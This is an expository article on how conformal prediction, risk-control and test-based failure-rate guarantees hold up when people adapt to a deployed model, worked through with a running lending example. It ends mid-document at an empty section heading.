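# Statistical safety guarantees when users adapt to the model

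## Statistical guarantees and users who respond to the model

A statistical guarantee for a predictive model is a proved statement that the model's error rate stays below a given level, under stated assumptions about how the data arise. Developers want such guarantees because modern models are hard to analyse from the inside. Even when developers cannot explain why a model works, they can measure its errors on a sample of cases and prove something about its future errors. The proof requires an assumption that connects the sample to future cases, usually that both come from the same source.

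People can change their behavior in response to a model. Someone who learns how a lender's model scores applications may fill in the form differently, manage money differently, or apply elsewhere. The model's inputs then depend on the model itself, and they may no longer resemble the sample that the developer collected before deployment. Strategic classification and performative prediction are the two fields that study this dependence.

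### The parts of a guarantee

Split conformal prediction is a method for attaching error margins to the predictions of any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives it in a general form, which a lender could use to put a range around each applicant's repayment capacity. The lender splits its past records into two halves and fits a model f to one half by any method. The other half is calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training and used to compute the error margin. For each of the n calibration records, the lender computes the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where x is the applicant's features and y is the true capacity. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes as its margin q the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the target error rate. With 99 records and α = 0.1, q is the 90th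 smallest error. Each new applicant gets the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. A theorem guarantees that the probability that this interval contains the applicant's true y, called the coverage, is at least 1 − α.

This guarantee bounds the chance of a miss, and a miss by one dollar counts the same as a miss by ten thousand. Other guarantees bound something closer to what the user cares about. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) bounds an expected loss, written R for risk, in which some mistakes weigh more than others. In its medical example, leaving a stroke out of the list of possible diagnoses carries a loss of 100, while leaving out "normal" carries a loss of 0.1.

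The probability in the conformal theorem is taken over the calibration records and the new applicant together. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, coverage is therefore guaranteed on average across inputs, not for any particular one. If a fifth of applicants are self-employed, a lender with 90% coverage overall might have 95% among salaried applicants and 70% among the self-employed. The average also runs over calibration samples, some of which will by chance contain unusually small errors and yield a margin that is too narrow. Bates and colleagues deal with such unlucky samples separately. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the risk is at most α, so δ limits how often the certifying procedure may go wrong.

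The theorem requires few assumptions. In the simplest version, the calibration records and the new applicant are independent draws from one distribution. A weaker condition is enough, called exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data points is the same in any order. The theorem holds however poor the model is, though a poor model produces large calibration errors and hence wide intervals. Bates and colleagues point out that the data for fitting the model may even come from a different distribution, provided that the calibration and test data share one. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on whether the people who apply next resemble the people in the calibration file.

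### Three families and what they assume about future inputs

Conformal prediction gives a set or interval that contains the true outcome with a stated probability if future cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

PAC-style bounds are named after "probably approximately correct" learning. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard version. Given enough independent examples, a learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ over those examples, a classifier whose error on new examples from the same distribution is below a chosen level.

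Certified robustness guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same when an input changes by no more than some distance r, the certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes classifiers that provably have this property. The guarantee requires no assumption about how likely any particular change is. However, the unchanged prediction may still be wrong, so turning a certified radius into an error rate also requires knowing how often the model is right on the original inputs, and therefore an assumption about where those inputs come from.

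### Three forms of user adaptation

User adaptation means any change in people's inputs, conduct or participation that the deployed model causes. The most familiar form is a change in inputs. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a finding that pupils' success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' household. If a school used this number to select pupils, parents would soon acquire books they didn't read, which would change the input x without changing the pupils.

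In other cases, the model changes the outcome y. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as a high default risk. The bank charges more interest, the higher payments strain the borrower, and the borrower defaults. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. For example, a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to return, the flag triggers follow-up care, and the patient stays well. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such settings. The hospital case shows why, because a warning that worked is recorded as a false alarm. These effects can occur without anyone trying to fool anyone else. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give another such example, in which drivers all take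 the route that a navigation system predicts to be fastest and so congest it.

The third form, changed participation, is easy to overlook because every individual record can stay truthful and every outcome can stay the same. Suppose freelancers hear that a lender's model disadvantages them and stop applying. The remaining applications are still honest, but they come from a different mix of people, and a coverage figure averaged over the old mix may not hold for the new one. Fybish and Susnjak describe a loop of this sort in which a group's share of the data shrinks with each retraining, in extreme cases until the group disappears. They also describe a related problem that originates with the lender. If the lender records repayment only for the loans it approved, its data leave out everyone it turned away, even if no applicant reacts to the model.

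### Drift, noise and overfitting

Guarantees also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with users' responses. A recession would lower repayment whichever model the lender used. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate this kind of drift from the model's own effect by writing the data distribution at time t as a mixture,

(1 − w) D(f) + w P,

where D(f) is the distribution that results from deploying model f, P is an outside distribution that the model does not influence, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the outside part. (Both w and P may change over time.) With w = 0 all change comes from the model, and with w = 1 none does. The lender can alter D(f) by choosing another f, whereas it can only follow P. Telling the two apart in practice is harder than writing the formula. A comparison of this year's applicants with last year's mixes both causes, and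 separating them takes something like a comparison group that never met the model.

Random noise is less of a worry than users' responses to the model. Applicants mistype their incomes, some too high and some too low, but the calibration file contains the same sorts of errors, so the margin q already allows for them. When users respond to the model, their changes go in a particular direction, which depends on the model. Cohen and colleagues begin with a well-known example from image recognition, in which classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary test images fail when someone deliberately makes a tiny change to an image.

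When users adapt to a model, the data change in response to it, whereas in overfitting to a test set, the developer adapts the model to the data. A developer who tries many models on one calibration set and keeps the one that looks best is choosing partly on chance features of that set. Hardt and colleagues note that their guarantee starts to degrade when people train enough different classifiers on a single dataset. For the same reason, *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) requires the calibration sample to be drawn after the developer has fixed the model. Fresh data from the old population fixes overfitting but doesn't account for user adaptation, because that population had not yet been exposed to the model.

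### Benefit, cost and best response

To prove anything about people's responses, one needs a model of them. Strategic classification, the field that takes its name from the paper by Hardt and colleagues, treats the matter as a game in two moves. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant, who has features x and knows f, may then replace x with some other x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant picks the x′ that makes

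f(x′) − c(x, x′)

as large as possible. This is the best response: the change of input that gives a user the greatest benefit after its cost. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant moves only if the cheapest route to acceptance costs less than 2.

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 10 and above, acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, and each extra point costs the applicant 1. Someone at 9 moves to 10 because the gain of 2 exceeds the cost of 1. Someone at 7 would need 3 points, which cost more than acceptance is worth, so they stay put. Anyone already at 10 or more also stays put. After deployment, nobody has a score between 8 and 10, and everyone who was in that range is now at exactly 10. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove that the same pattern holds for linear classifiers with many features when each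 feature has its own fixed cost per unit of change. Those who move change only the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost, and they stop at the boundary.

The response differs when the reward rises steadily with the score, as it might if a better score meant a larger loan. Mahrous and Di Pietro work through the case where the score is θ·x, a weighted sum of the features with weights θ, and the cost of a move is c times its squared length. An applicant with features x moves to the x′ that maximises θ·x′ − c‖x′ − x‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x + θ/(2c), so every applicant makes the same move, wherever they started, and every score rises by ‖θ‖²/(2c), which doubles if c is halved.

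Both versions assume that people know the classifier and their own costs, and that a developer who wants to anticipate them knows those costs too. Hardt and colleagues concede that no cost function will be perfectly realistic. When they tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, they let the real amount of gaming fall above or below what their cost function implied, and their classifier still beat a standard one. This is some evidence that the method tolerates small errors in the cost function, but it does not show what happens when people do not know the classifier at all.

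### Gaming and improvement

A loan applicant might raise their predicted score by borrowing money from a cousin for a week to make their bank statement look healthy, or by spending a year paying down debt. Both improve the reported features, but only paying down debt makes the applicant more able to repay a loan. Changing the features without changing the true outcome is called gaming, and changing both is called improvement.

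Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that the distinction depends on what causes what. Suppose a software company favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. If programmers contribute because they are already skilled, an applicant who contributes more to please the company doesn't become a better programmer, but if contributing builds skill, the applicant does. Both explanations can fit the company's existing records, which show only that skill and contributions are correlated. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average of y after people have responded minus the average before. They prove that designing a classifier that reliably produces improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure that links the features to the outcome.

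Sorting the features into causal and non-causal ones isn't enough either. In one of their examples, the classifier uses only a feature that has no effect on the outcome, yet people improve because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone.

A guarantee about prediction errors depends on how closely changes in y match changes in f(x). If an applicant's actions raise both the prediction and true capacity by one unit, the error y − f(x) does not change. If capacity rises by only half a unit, the model overestimates it by an extra half unit. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that a person who moves to new features takes on the repayment probability that people with those features had in the original data. This assumption lies between pure gaming and perfect improvement. Financial discipline may well work this way, but a deposit from a cousin does not, and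 a lender cannot tell from data collected before deployment which kind of change applicants will make.

### The distribution map and its sensitivity

Strategic classification starts from individuals and their costs, while performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues founded as a field in 2020, describes only the aggregate result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry behind the field to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone.

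The central object is the distribution map D, which assigns to each deployed model f the distribution D(f) of features and outcomes that its deployment produces. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(f) is the same for every f. Strategic classification is another special case, in which D(f) is the distribution after everyone has made a best response to f. The map covers changes in inputs, outcomes and participation, because all of them alter the joint distribution of x and y. The definition is general, but a developer cannot work out from it what D is. In the basic version, deploying the same model always gives the same distribution, however long people have had to get used to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention this as one of the simplifications that later work relaxes.

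To say how far people have moved the data, one needs a distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Suppose 90% of borrowers repay before deployment and 80% repay after it. The only two events to compare are repayment and default, and the probability of each has changed by 10 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.1. This distance can never exceed 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro choose it because "the interval contains the true outcome" is also an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the total variation distance. An interval with 90% coverage under one distribution therefore has at least 80% coverage under any other distribution at distance 0.1.

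Sensitivity, written L, is the most that the data distribution can change per unit of change in the model. In symbols, D has sensitivity L if

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g)

for every pair of models f and g, where d measures how different the two models are. Mahrous and Di Pietro compute L for a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold. Receiving a loan changes the probability of repayment by an amount λ, and the scores are nowhere more densely packed than B. Moving the threshold affects only the people whose decision flips, which gives L = λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, for instance, L is 0.4, and moving the threshold by 0.1 shifts the distribution by at most 0.04. A strong effect of loans makes L large, and so does a crowd of applicants near the threshold.

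The value of L depends on the units of d, so a sensitivity of 0.4 is meaningless without knowing how the distance between models is measured. Total variation also ignores how far people move, which can make it impossible to find a finite L. Suppose the applicants who crowd at the cutoff of 10 make up 15% of the total. If the cutoff rises to 10.01, those who still find it worthwhile stop at 10.01 instead. The share of applicants with a score of exactly 10 falls from 15% to zero, so the total variation distance is at least 0.15. The same is true if the cutoff rises by one thousandth or any smaller amount, so no finite L works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other, and which is tiny in this case. But a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself prevent a large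 change in the probability of an event, such as coverage.

### A lender as the running example

The simplest example of how user adaptation affects a guarantee has one parameter, u. A lender predicts an applicant's repayment capacity y from reported features x. Before deployment, the error y − f(x) follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the lender overestimates as often as it underestimates. After deployment, applicants learn to report features that raise the prediction f(x) by u, measured in standard deviations of the error, while y stays the same. The error then follows a normal distribution with mean −u and variance 1, so the lender overestimates capacity by u on average.

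The steadily rising reward described earlier would produce such a shift, with u = ‖θ‖²/(2c). If θ has length 2 and c is 4, then u is 0.5.

Total variation distance converts u into a difference in probability. Two normal curves of equal width differ most in the probability that the error falls below the midpoint between their means. With u = 1, the midpoint is −0.5. Before deployment 31% of errors fall below it, and afterwards 69% do, so the distance is about 0.38. With u = 0.5, the distance is about 0.20.

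The example assumes that everyone shifts by the same u, nobody improves, and nobody stops applying. Csillag and colleagues' *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) also holds the outcome fixed while the features change, an assumption the paper calls restrictive but typical of the field. If applicants' efforts also raise true capacity by v, the mean error in the example becomes v − u, and pure gaming is the case v = 0. The lender cannot estimate u or v from the records it holds on the day of deployment, because both were zero when it collected them.

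## Conformal prediction and the assumption of exchangeability

The lender's interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q is one case of a more general recipe. The lender first chooses a score s(x, y), a function that is large when the outcome y looks unusual for someone with features x. The absolute error |y − f(x)| is a common choice. Dividing that error by an estimate of how unpredictable each applicant is would give wider intervals to people with irregular incomes. As before, the threshold q comes from the n calibration records, and it is now the score at rank

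k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new applicant with features x contains every y for which s(x, y) ≤ q. The outcome need not be a number. For a hospital, the set would list every diagnosis whose score is at most q. When k is larger than n, no calibration score has that rank, and the set has to include every possible outcome. At α = 0.1 this happens with fewer than nine records.

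### The rank argument

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof of coverage that is only a few lines long. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the new applicant's score at their true outcome, and suppose that no two scores are equal.

1. The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score.
2. This happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, because both conditions mean that at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it.
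3. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
4. The probability that its rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

Only step 3 uses exchangeability. The lender fitted f on other records, so the score is a fixed function of each record, and exchangeable records give exchangeable scores. With 99 records and α = 0.1, the coverage is exactly 90/100. In general, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are hardly wider than they need to be.

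Step 4 gives an average over calibration samples, but a lender has only one, and its coverage depends partly on which records that sample happens to contain. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the records are independent draws from one distribution, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 99 records, the mean is 90%, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and roughly 6% of lenders would get coverage below 85%. With 999 records, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A lender that wants some assurance about its own sample can set its threshold for slightly higher coverage than it needs. With 999 records, a threshold set for 91.5% coverage gives it roughly a 95% chance of getting at least 90%, which corresponds to δ = 0.05. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, not just exchangeability.

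### What changes at release

The people in the calibration file applied before the model was in use, while the new applicant applies afterwards and may have learned how the model scores applications. The model overestimates this applicant by u on average but has no such bias on the people in the file, so the records are not exchangeable and step 3 fails. With u = 1 and 99 calibration records, the new score is among the top ten of the 100 scores about 26% of the time, compared with 10% under exchangeability.

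More calibration data from before release cannot fix this. A million old records would remove nearly all of the sampling error in the lender's threshold, but the threshold would still be estimated for applicants as they behaved before release, not after it.

Coverage cannot fall arbitrarily far if the distribution has moved only a little. Let P be the distribution of applicants before release and Q the distribution afterwards. Mahrous and Di Pietro bound the loss as follows. Once the lender has its calibration sample, q is a fixed number, and "the score is at most q" is an event, so its probability under Q is at least its probability under P minus TV(P, Q). This holds for every calibration sample, so it also holds on average over them, and the average probability under P is at least 1 − α by the rank argument. Hence

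coverage after release ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

The argument makes no use of why the distribution moved. It applies to gaming, improvement, changed participation and recessions alike.

### The lender's coverage

In the running example, 90% of errors before release lie within 1.645 of zero, so a large calibration sample gives q ≈ 1.645. After release the mean error is −u, and the coverage is

Φ(1.645 − u) − Φ(−1.645 − u),

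where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The total variation distance between the two error distributions is 2Φ(u/2) − 1. The table compares the true coverage with two lower bounds, which differ in whether they measure the distance between the errors or between their absolute values.

| Shift u | True coverage | Bound from errors | Bound from absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
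| 0.5 | 86% | 70% | 84% |
| 1 | 74% | 52% | 69% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 33% |

The bound from the errors is so much lower than the true coverage because total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. At u = 1 that event is an error below −0.5, but many such errors are still within 1.645 of zero, so the intervals still contain the outcome. The changes in the two tails also partly cancel, since the share of applicants whom the lender overestimates by more than 1.645 rises from 5% to 26%, while the share whom it underestimates by that much falls from 5% to 0.4%. For small shifts the loss of coverage is roughly 0.17u² and the total variation distance is roughly 0.4u. At u = 0.1 coverage falls by less than a fifth of a percentage point, while the bound allows for a fall of four percentage points.

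Most of the gap disappears when one compares absolute errors, the scores that the conformal procedure uses. The coverage event depends on each record only through its score, so the proof needs only the distance between the score distributions. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same point about a related bound, and add that full records with many features may be far apart even when their scores are similar. For the lender, the distance between complete application forms could be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

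The cancellation depends on the interval having two sides. Suppose the lender wants only a lower limit on each applicant's capacity and uses the score f(x) − y, which is large when the prediction is too high. The 90% threshold is 1.282, and coverage at u = 1 falls to 61%, compared with 74% for the two-sided interval. At u = 2 it is 24%, barely above the 22% that the cruder bound guarantees. The one-sided figures are probably more relevant to a lender, because it loses money when it overestimates applicants' capacity.

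Real data also suggest that the overall size of a shift is a poor predictor of the loss of coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines how the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020 affected eight classification tasks from a supply-chain benchmark. The drop in coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Standard measures of distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. The study covers only eight tasks, and the shift was caused by a pandemic rather than by people responding to a model. Still, a lender that monitors only whether its applicants look different would learn little about whether its intervals still have the intended coverage.

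A shift can also raise coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that if outcomes become less variable over time, intervals based on old thresholds will be too wide, and that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

### Importance weights

If the lender knows how the new applicants differ from the old ones, it can do better than bound the damage. Tibshirani and colleagues treat the case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features x changes but the distribution of y given x stays the same. Their method gives each calibration record a weight

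w(x) = (probability density of x after release) / (density of x before release).

The lender then sets its threshold at the smallest score for which the calibration records at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new applicant's weight, which the procedure places at an infinite score as a precaution. When all weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The proof uses the same rank argument, but with unequal probabilities. Given the n + 1 scores but not which one is the new applicant's, the probability that a particular score belongs to that applicant is proportional to the score's weight.

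Weighting can sometimes restore coverage after a change in who applies. Suppose a lender has 95% coverage among salaried applicants and 70% among the self-employed, who are a fifth of the total. Word spreads that its model favors the self-employed, and their share rises to half. Coverage falls from 90% to 82.5%. If repayment within each group has not changed, the lender can give each salaried record the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each self-employed record 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and coverage returns to at least 90%.

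The weights reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 80 salaried and 20 self-employed records, the effective size is 64, so the 100 weighted records carry about as much information as 64 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features. They created a shift by oversampling test records with low values of one feature and high values of another. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. The researchers also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its probabilities into odds, which gave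 91.0% coverage. This estimate requires new inputs but not their outcomes. The test conditions favored the method, because there were few features and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumes. The other classifier sometimes produced infinite weights until the researchers capped its probabilities.

### Where weights fail

Gaming violates the assumption behind these weights because it changes the distribution of y given the reported x, even when no one's y changes. Before release, applicants whose features gave a prediction of 10 had a true capacity of 10 on average. After release, the applicants with those features include people who raised their prediction by u, whose average capacity is 10 − u. In the running example, if the errors have the same distribution at every x, even perfect weights on x have no effect. The weighted errors still follow a normal distribution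 with mean 0 and variance 1, so the threshold stays at 1.645 and coverage at u = 1 stays at 74%.

The weights would work if applicants' true ability to repay changed along with their features. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that people take on the repayment probability of their new features, which amounts to covariate shift. So whether the weights help against strategic applicants depends on how much of the applicants' effort improves their ability to repay.

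Weighted conformal methods also fail when the model's decisions change outcomes directly. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, loans change repayment but the distribution of credit scores stays fixed. Every weight on x therefore equals 1, and the weighted method is identical to the unweighted one.

In principle, weights can handle any of these cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage holds under a general shift if each record's weight is the ratio of the new to the old joint density of x and y. To compute that ratio, the lender must know how outcomes respond to the model, which is usually what it is trying to find out. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the method as practical mainly when the ratio depends on x alone or on y alone. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024), which studies coverage for a single calibration sample, also assumes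 that the density ratio is known.

A ratio may not exist, because the weights are finite only if every kind of applicant who appears after release could also have appeared before it. The applicants who cluster at a cutoff of exactly 10 break this condition. If scores varied continuously before release, a score of exactly 10 had probability zero, so no reweighting of the old records can represent the cluster.

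If the lender doesn't know the exact ratio but can list candidates that include it, the lender can compute the threshold for each candidate and use the largest, and the coverage guarantee still holds. But a longer list means wider intervals, and a list of all possible ratios may make the intervals too wide to be informative.

### Fixed weights for data that are not exchangeable

Barber and colleagues drop the requirement to know the shift. Their method gives each calibration record a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the lender chooses in advance without looking at the data, and gives the new applicant a weight of 1. For records with any joint distribution, coverage is at least

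1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the list of scores and the same list after record i and the new applicant trade places. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights have cost nothing in coverage. The lender needs only a rough idea of which records resemble the new applicant.

Giving recent data more weight suits gradual drift. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while a version that gave more weight to recent data stayed close to it. However, the bound is loose. For independent records, dᵢ can be almost twice the distance between the old and new score distributions. At u = 1, the bound with equal weights guarantees the lender about 53% coverage, compared with 69% from the simpler argument.

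Fixed weights do little to reduce the possible loss from a sudden change such as the model's release. On the first day, every calibration record predates the model, so every dᵢ has the same value d. If W is the sum of the weights, the possible loss is d·W/(1 + W). Smaller weights reduce it, but the threshold is finite only if the calibration records hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, which means W/(1 + W) ≥ 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the lender can therefore reduce the possible loss only from d to 0.9d without making the intervals infinite.

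The method becomes useful once post-release outcomes arrive. Nine of them are enough for a finite interval at α = 0.1 with no weight on the old records, although the threshold is then the largest of the nine scores. A lender, however, may have to wait years to find out who repaid.

### Feedback covariate shift

In the cases so far, the new applicant is independent of the lender's records once the model is fixed. Sometimes, though, the model's training data determine which inputs come next and are also used to measure its errors. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study this dependence in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their main example is a protein engineer who measures the brightness of some fluorescent proteins, fits a model to the results, and uses it to propose a new protein that should be brighter. A chance error in the measurements affects both the model and the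 choice of the next protein, so the engineer tends to pick proteins whose brightness the model overestimates.

Under feedback covariate shift, the training data are independent draws from one distribution. These data then determine a new distribution of inputs, by any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the records. The test input comes from this new distribution, but the distribution of its outcome given the input is the same as in the training data.

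Ordinary importance weights use a single new distribution. Here the new distribution depends on the training set, and the weights have to account for that. For each training record i, the engineer imagines that the newly designed protein had been in the training set in place of protein i. The weight of record i is the probability density with which the design procedure would then have proposed protein i, divided by protein i's density under the original distribution. Since the brightness of the new protein is unknown, the engineer repeats the calculation for each candidate value and keeps the values whose scores are not too large. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting set has coverage of at least 1 − α for any prediction algorithm.

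Computing a prediction set can require fitting many models. In the protein experiments, the training sets had 96, 192 or 384 proteins, and there were 111 candidate values, from 0 to 2.2 in steps of 0.02. With 96 proteins, a direct calculation would fit 97 × 111 = 10,767 models for one prediction set. The experiments used linear models, whose predictions depend on the candidate value in a simple way, so 97 fits are enough. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the problem by setting some records aside for calibration. Given the fitted model, those records are independent of the new protein, and ordinary importance weights apply.

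Protein design satisfies the method's assumptions unusually well. The engineer writes the procedure that proposes new proteins and often knows how the original ones were generated, so both densities are available before anyone makes the new protein. A protein's brightness also does not depend on what a model predicted for it. However, proteins far from the training data get large weights and wide prediction sets.

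Before releasing the model, the lender has no sample of applicants' responses from which to estimate weights. Some weeks later, it can use new applications to correct for a changed mix of applicants, but it needs repayment data to tell whether applicants with the same features are still as able to repay as before. The lender could instead choose a threshold that holds for every response in a stated set, as in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, recalibrate on data collected once retraining no longer changes the model, or adjust the threshold as outcomes come in, as in adaptive conformal inference.

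## Failure rates certified by testing

Conformal prediction adjusts an interval until it misses the outcome at an acceptable rate. A developer can instead leave the model as it is, run it on a test sample, count the failures, and compute an upper limit on the failure rate. This method suits systems whose outputs are clearly right or wrong, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax deadlines or a filter that blocks malicious messages.

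### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the developer fixes the model, draws n test inputs independently from a distribution P, and marks each output as a success or a failure. If the model fails with probability p on an input from P, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. After observing k failures, the developer computes the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound, which is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ. For any true p, the bound falls below p with probability at most δ over the random draw of test inputs.

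With no failures, the calculation is short. A model with failure rate p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the bound

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound (δ = 0.05) on its failure rate is about 0.1%. Reaching the same bound at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. Three failures in 3,000 trials would raise the 95% bound to about 0.26%.

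Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1, including partial failures. If R̂ is the average loss in the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk R satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For 3,000 trials without a failure, this inequality gives a bound of 2.2%, which is 22 times the exact bound. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million trials. The inequality is loose here because it allows for losses that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1, while a loss that is almost always 0 hardly varies. Bates and colleagues present this simple version only as an illustration and advise using the exact binomial bound whenever every loss is 0 or 1.

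As with calibration data, the developer has to finalize the model before testing it. Otherwise the bound must hold for every model they might have picked, which is the kind of bound studied in learning theory.

### Choosing a threshold by testing

Many systems have a setting λ that the developer can adjust, such as how readily a filter blocks messages. Let a larger λ mean more caution and a smaller loss. Bates and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at every λ, and choose the smallest λ beyond which all the bounds stay below α.

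The procedure tries many thresholds, but the proof needs the bound to hold at only one of them, the threshold λ* where the true risk equals α. The procedure fails only if it chooses a λ below λ*, which means the bound at λ* came out below α even though the true risk there is exactly α. A bound at one fixed threshold falls below the true risk with probability at most δ, so the procedure fails with probability at most δ.

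This argument fails if more caution can sometimes increase the loss. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) instead run a separate hypothesis test for each setting. The null hypothesis is that the setting's risk exceeds α, and a small p-value is evidence against it. With N settings, the developer can accept those whose p-value is at most δ/N, or fix an order in advance, test each setting in turn at the full level δ, and stop at the first one that does not pass. Either way, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting has a risk of at most α. The developer may choose among the accepted settings by any criterion, even one computed from the same data.

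A weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration samples, needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where losses lie between 0 and 1 and fall as λ rises. The added 1 stands for the worst loss that the new case could have. To see why this works, imagine a threshold computed from all n + 1 cases, with the new case's real loss in place of the 1. By exchangeability, the expected loss of the new case at that threshold equals the average over all n + 1 cases, which is at most α. The actual threshold is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is no larger. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the two ideas in this proof: a monotonic loss makes the choice of threshold stable, and stability then gives risk control.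 Other stable procedures can therefore use the second step.

"Conformal Risk Control" reports a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The target was to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed 9.87% on average. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

All these methods assume the risk at each λ is fixed. If changing λ also changes what users submit, the risk curve measured before release no longer applies. Performative risk control addresses this case.

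### The operational profile

For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, the failing inputs form a fixed set F, and the failure rate in testing is P(F), the probability that an input from P is in F. After release, inputs come from some other distribution Q, so the failure rate is Q(F), although F is the same. The proofs above bound only P(F), and they apply to future inputs only if Q = P. The test also doesn't help the developer guess Q(F), because it may not reveal which inputs are in F. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, for example, the developer hasn't identified any input in F.

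A software failure rate estimated by testing holds only for a stated operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines this profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and recommends it as a guide to testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that when tests are used to support a reliability figure, each test case must have the same probability in testing as in real operation.

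*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) says the profile is difficult, if not impossible, to know exactly before release, although similar products and market research can give a rough estimate. When users adapt, the profile after release can also depend on where the system fails. People may seek out an input because the model fails on it, whereas the faults that trigger an industrial protection system do not become more common when the software handles them badly.

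### Copied failures and repeated tries

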